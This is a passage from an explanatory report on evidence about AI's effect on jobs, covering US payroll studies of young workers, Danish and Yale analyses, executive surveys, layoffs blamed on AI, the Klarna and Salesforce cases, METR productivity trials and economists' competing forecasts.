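Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Education explains about half. With all three factors included, the margin of error runs from a shortfall of 19 points to a gain of 3, so the result is compatible with no effect.

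The education result is hard to interpret. The market for new graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be affecting graduate jobs in particular, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

Two other problems remain. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) traces most of that difference to education, health care and public administration. The paper describes its findings as early indicators and doesn't claim to have measured what AI caused.

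### Denmark, Yale and the executives

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard collected data on who uses AI, which the US study lacks. They surveyed Danish workers and employers about chatbots and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in pay and hours between users and non-users, and between workplaces that had and hadn't adopted chatbots. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. It found no effects even for intensive users, workplaces that had invested heavily, or early-career jobs.

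*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the latest version, reports the same result for pay and hours but puts more emphasis on changes within jobs. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, workers reported benefits, and new AI-related tasks were widespread. Humlum argues that anyone who looks only at headline employment and wage figures will miss a change already under way.

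The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, asks whether Americans are moving between occupations unusually fast. It compares the mix of occupations at two dates:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| s_{i,t} - s_{i,0} \right|$$

Here $s_{i,0}$ is the share of workers in occupation $i$ at the start and $s_{i,t}$ is the share at a later date. If clerks fell from 10% of workers to 7% and nurses rose by the same three points, $D$ would be 3%. In October 2025 the lab found that the mix of occupations had changed only about one percentage point more since ChatGPT's release than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread. Part of the change had begun before ChatGPT. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the lab's early 2026 update of the analysis among the sources that dispute any large effect of AI on jobs.

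*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports a survey in which the central banks of Britain and Germany, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and Macquarie University put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, according to NBER's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

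The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. They expected about two-thirds of that cut to come from reduced hiring. US executives expected a cut of 1.2%, while US employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of executives, also found little sign of an overall fall in employment in the near term. But larger companies expected cuts, and routine clerical work, which includes much invoice checking, was already shrinking.

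### How these findings fit together

The studies sound contradictory, but they measured different things at different times:

| Study | Data up to | Who is compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed US occupations | 19% shortfall |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | About two years after ChatGPT | Danish users and non-users of chatbots, and their workplaces | No effect above 2% on pay or hours |
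| Yale Budget Lab | Mid-2025 for the figure above | The US mix of occupations now and in earlier periods | Slightly faster change |
| Yotzov and colleagues | January 2026 | None: executives judge their own firms | Over 90% report no effect on employment |

A large fall in employment among young workers can be a very small share of a company's jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A fall of 11% among those workers is therefore at most about 0.6% of all jobs. In a company of 200 people, that is roughly one fewer graduate hired, which an executive could easily overlook or attribute to a slow year.

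Surveys of workers have a related weakness, because they leave out people whom no firm hired. Comparing chatbot users with non-users can also miss an effect that both groups share. If accounting firms everywhere hire fewer trainees because of AI, accountants may keep their usual hours whether or not they use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of workplaces should detect some of this effect, and their finding for early-career jobs conflicts with the American one.

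The difference in dates may explain part of that conflict. The Danish results describe workers with the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, while the American data runs into the period when agents could do hours of work unaided. By the same measure, the US shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Articles can also make old data look new, as when *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) presented the executive survey as the latest evidence in August, seven months after the last answers came in.

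### Layoffs blamed on AI

The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. It tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026, employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 job cuts, 28% of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

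| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts has more than quadrupled, while the total has fallen by 41%. Much of that fall is unrelated to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of the 2025 total to the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce and its contractors. Without those federal cuts, the total would still have fallen by about a fifth.

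All the cuts blamed on AI in eleven months come to fewer jobs than the US economy added in October alone. Some of the announced cuts may take years or never happen. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, naming AI among the reasons.

A few large announcements can dominate a month's job-cut total. *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026) reported that employers cited AI more than any other reason for three months running in the spring, but they blamed it for only 1,265 cuts in October. That number rose 16-fold the next month, much faster than the technology improved. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) reports that cuts in Ohio rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. A four-year plan by Procter & Gamble, which has its headquarters there, may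 account for much of that increase. Insurers also announced 5,711 cuts, a record for the industry, and Allstate named AI as a factor in its own.

Nobody checks whether AI is the real reason for the job cuts that employers attribute to it. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, as saying there is no sign in the data of AI replacing workers in large numbers. Employers may name AI because it sounds better to shareholders than over-hiring or falling sales.

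Some evidence suggests that employers blame AI for job cuts they are making for other reasons. When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, its memo to staff called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said the company had to be leaner. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". Since March 2025, New York state has asked employers to tick a box on official layoff notices if automation is a reason. By early 2026 about 160 companies had filed notices, and none had ticked it. This doesn't prove that AI played no part, because employers may leave the box blank to avoid questions from officials. But if a company tells investors that AI is a reason for its layoffs and leaves it off the government form, there is good reason to doubt one of the two statements.

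Announcing layoffs tied to AI does little to impress investors. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, examined how share prices reacted and found an average return close to zero, Tangermann reports. Ma also argues that these layoffs make staff hostile to AI, which makes it less useful to the company.

Challenger's count can also understate AI's effect on jobs. A company that stops hiring trainees because AI does their work announces no layoffs, so it is not in the count. Since most of the American shortfall comes from reduced hiring, the count may miss AI's largest effect while including cuts that had little to do with AI.

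### Klarna and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the standard example of a company replacing workers with AI and then hiring people again. In February 2024 it said that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a person.

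The reversal was narrower than many headlines suggested. Klarna had wrongly expected AI to handle every kind of conversation acceptably, but it kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna still needed far fewer people than before. It had shrunk from about 5,500 employees in 2022 to about 2,900, mostly by not replacing people who left.

Salesforce, a business software company, went ahead with a similar change after Klarna's admission. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut the customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling so many cases. The company confirmed that it no longer needed to fill support posts as they became vacant, and said it had moved hundreds of the staff into other work, such as sales. The number of people who lost their jobs is therefore smaller than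 the number of support jobs cut.

Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither was neutral. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Salesforce sells the kind of AI agents it was praising. Still, the two cases match the payroll data in that the companies relied heavily on leaving posts empty when AI took over work.

### Trials of what AI adds to output

A company can claim that AI has doubled its staff's productivity without knowing how much they would have produced otherwise. A randomised trial addresses this by randomly assigning which people use AI, or which tasks they use it for.

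In early 2025 METR, the group that measures time horizons, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The 19% figure, which critics of AI still quote, applies to models that are now very old and programmers who already knew their code thoroughly. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new group 4% less. Both estimates have wide margins of error, from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one.

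METR considered even these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The trial therefore probably missed some of the largest gains, and METR said in February 2026 that it would redesign it.

The finding from the first trial that has held up best is that people badly misjudged how AI affected their own work. The programmers' estimates were off by about 39 percentage points, and they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. This is a reason to doubt an engineer who feels twice as fast, and equally an executive who says AI has made no difference, because neither has seen how the same work would have gone without AI.

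Other work has produced clearer gains. Tawil describes a randomised trial at Procter & Gamble in which employees developed ideas for new products. Individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. The company could respond by employing fewer people or by developing more products, and the trial can't show which it will do. The division the company now plans to shrink also makes and ships products, so the trial isn't evidence that AI can do that division's work.

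### When slow adoption is a good explanation

AI may be able to do much more work than employers have given it. In the executive survey, 69% of firms used AI, but executives asked about their own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. US employees averaged 1.8 hours. Even if each of those 1.8 hours produced as much as two ordinary hours, the gain over a 40-hour week would be less than 5%. At that level of use, even a very capable model could have little effect on national statistics.

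New technology has been slow to take effect before. Factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity, because owners first had to redesign the factory floor. Computers spread through offices for decades before economists could see much effect on productivity, a puzzle associated with Robert Solow. Humlum and Vestergaard see a similar gap in Denmark between the use of AI and its measured effects.

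A company that adopts an invoice agent has to do tedious administrative work, the equivalent of redesigning the factory floor. It has to connect the agent to an old accounting system, decide which payments the agent may approve, and settle who is liable if it pays a fraudster. Tawil also points to the work of checking. If a model is right 99% of the time but nobody knows which 1% is wrong, a person may still have to check everything. Licensing rules slow adoption further in medicine, law and finance.

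But forecasters can use the same explanation to excuse almost any failed prediction. If someone forecasts in 2026 that AI will replace most accountants by 2028, and the accountants are still working then, the forecaster can say that the AI was ready and the firms were slow. Even if that is true, the forecast would still be wrong, because predicting when AI will replace workers also means predicting how fast companies will change. Suleyman's forecast about professional tasks included such a prediction if "fully automated" meant that firms would hand the work over, but not if it meant only that the technology would be capable of it.

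If slow adoption is all that hides AI's effect on jobs, firms that adopted early should already need fewer people for the same work. Klarna and Salesforce apparently do, at least in customer service. The Danish workplaces that had invested heavily in chatbots did not, although they were using much weaker systems. Repeating the Danish comparison with the agents of 2026 would test this explanation far better than waiting for national unemployment to rise.

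Sceptics can also misuse the argument that adoption is slow. If they expect AI to spread over decades, they can call any amount of change gradual unless they say in advance how much change, within how many years, would prove them wrong.

### What economists and others expect next

Tawil argues that people disagree about jobs mostly because they disagree about when AI will be able to do many work tasks reliably and how strongly new jobs will form.

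| | When AI does many tasks reliably | How strongly new jobs form |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek | Within 5 to 10 years | Weakly |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu | In more than 10 years | Moderately, as people move into supervising AI |
| David Autor | No single date | Possibly strongly, with the right policies |

Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs making up for all the losses. He reasons that earlier machines improved over decades and affected particular industries, so displaced workers had time to move to other industries, whereas AI is improving within years and across many kinds of office work at once. Korinek, an economist, thinks labour itself could become optional for the economy if companies succeed in building AGI.

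Their argument is strongest where people want only a fixed amount of something. Tawil's example is a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service tills and one employee to watch them. Automatic tills don't lead customers to buy more groceries, so three jobs disappear. When power looms spread in the early nineteenth century, wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply for a similar reason.

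Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology" and expect its large effects to take decades. They point to reliability, or whether a system behaves consistently and fails in predictable ways. In their tests, OpenAI's models from the end of 2025 were not much more reliable than those from 18 months earlier. Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 2024 that neither theory nor data supported the most optimistic forecasts about productivity.

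In April 2026, Tawil cited the Remote Labor Index as evidence of how poorly AI did on complex freelance work, because the best system had completed only 4.17% of the projects. By November, the best score was 41.3%. The increase weakens one argument for patience, that AI lacks the ability, but doesn't affect the argument that companies change slowly.

Autor, whose work on tacit knowledge explained why many jobs had been hard to computerize, thinks AI could help people without elite training do more expert work. He calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". He also describes demand for health care, education and computer code as almost limitless, so people might buy much more of them if they became cheaper. Tawil mentions a study of Finnish manufacturers in which firms that bought new automated machinery increased employment by 23%, because they used it to make new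 products. In farming, by contrast, productivity rose so much faster than demand for food that most jobs disappeared.

The payroll data doesn't yet show whether Amodei or Autor is right. Amodei would predict the loss of entry-level hiring, and Autor would hope for the growth in employment among experienced workers. The evidence of replacement would be much stronger if the gap clearly extended to workers aged 26 to 30, or if dismissals rose. In the firms tracked since 2021, workers of that age in the most exposed occupations were about 7 points behind those in the least exposed, but only 1 point behind after accounting for interest rates, education and working from home.

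Software engineering may be the first profession to show how AI affects jobs, since AI has taken over more of its central task than in almost any other profession. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that he would be willing to bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote, largely because AI makes them more useful. He didn't say whether he would measure demand by jobs, vacancies or pay. The choice matters because companies could employ more experienced engineers and pay them more while hiring hardly any beginners. Patel would then win his bet even though new computer science graduates might still be unable to find jobs.
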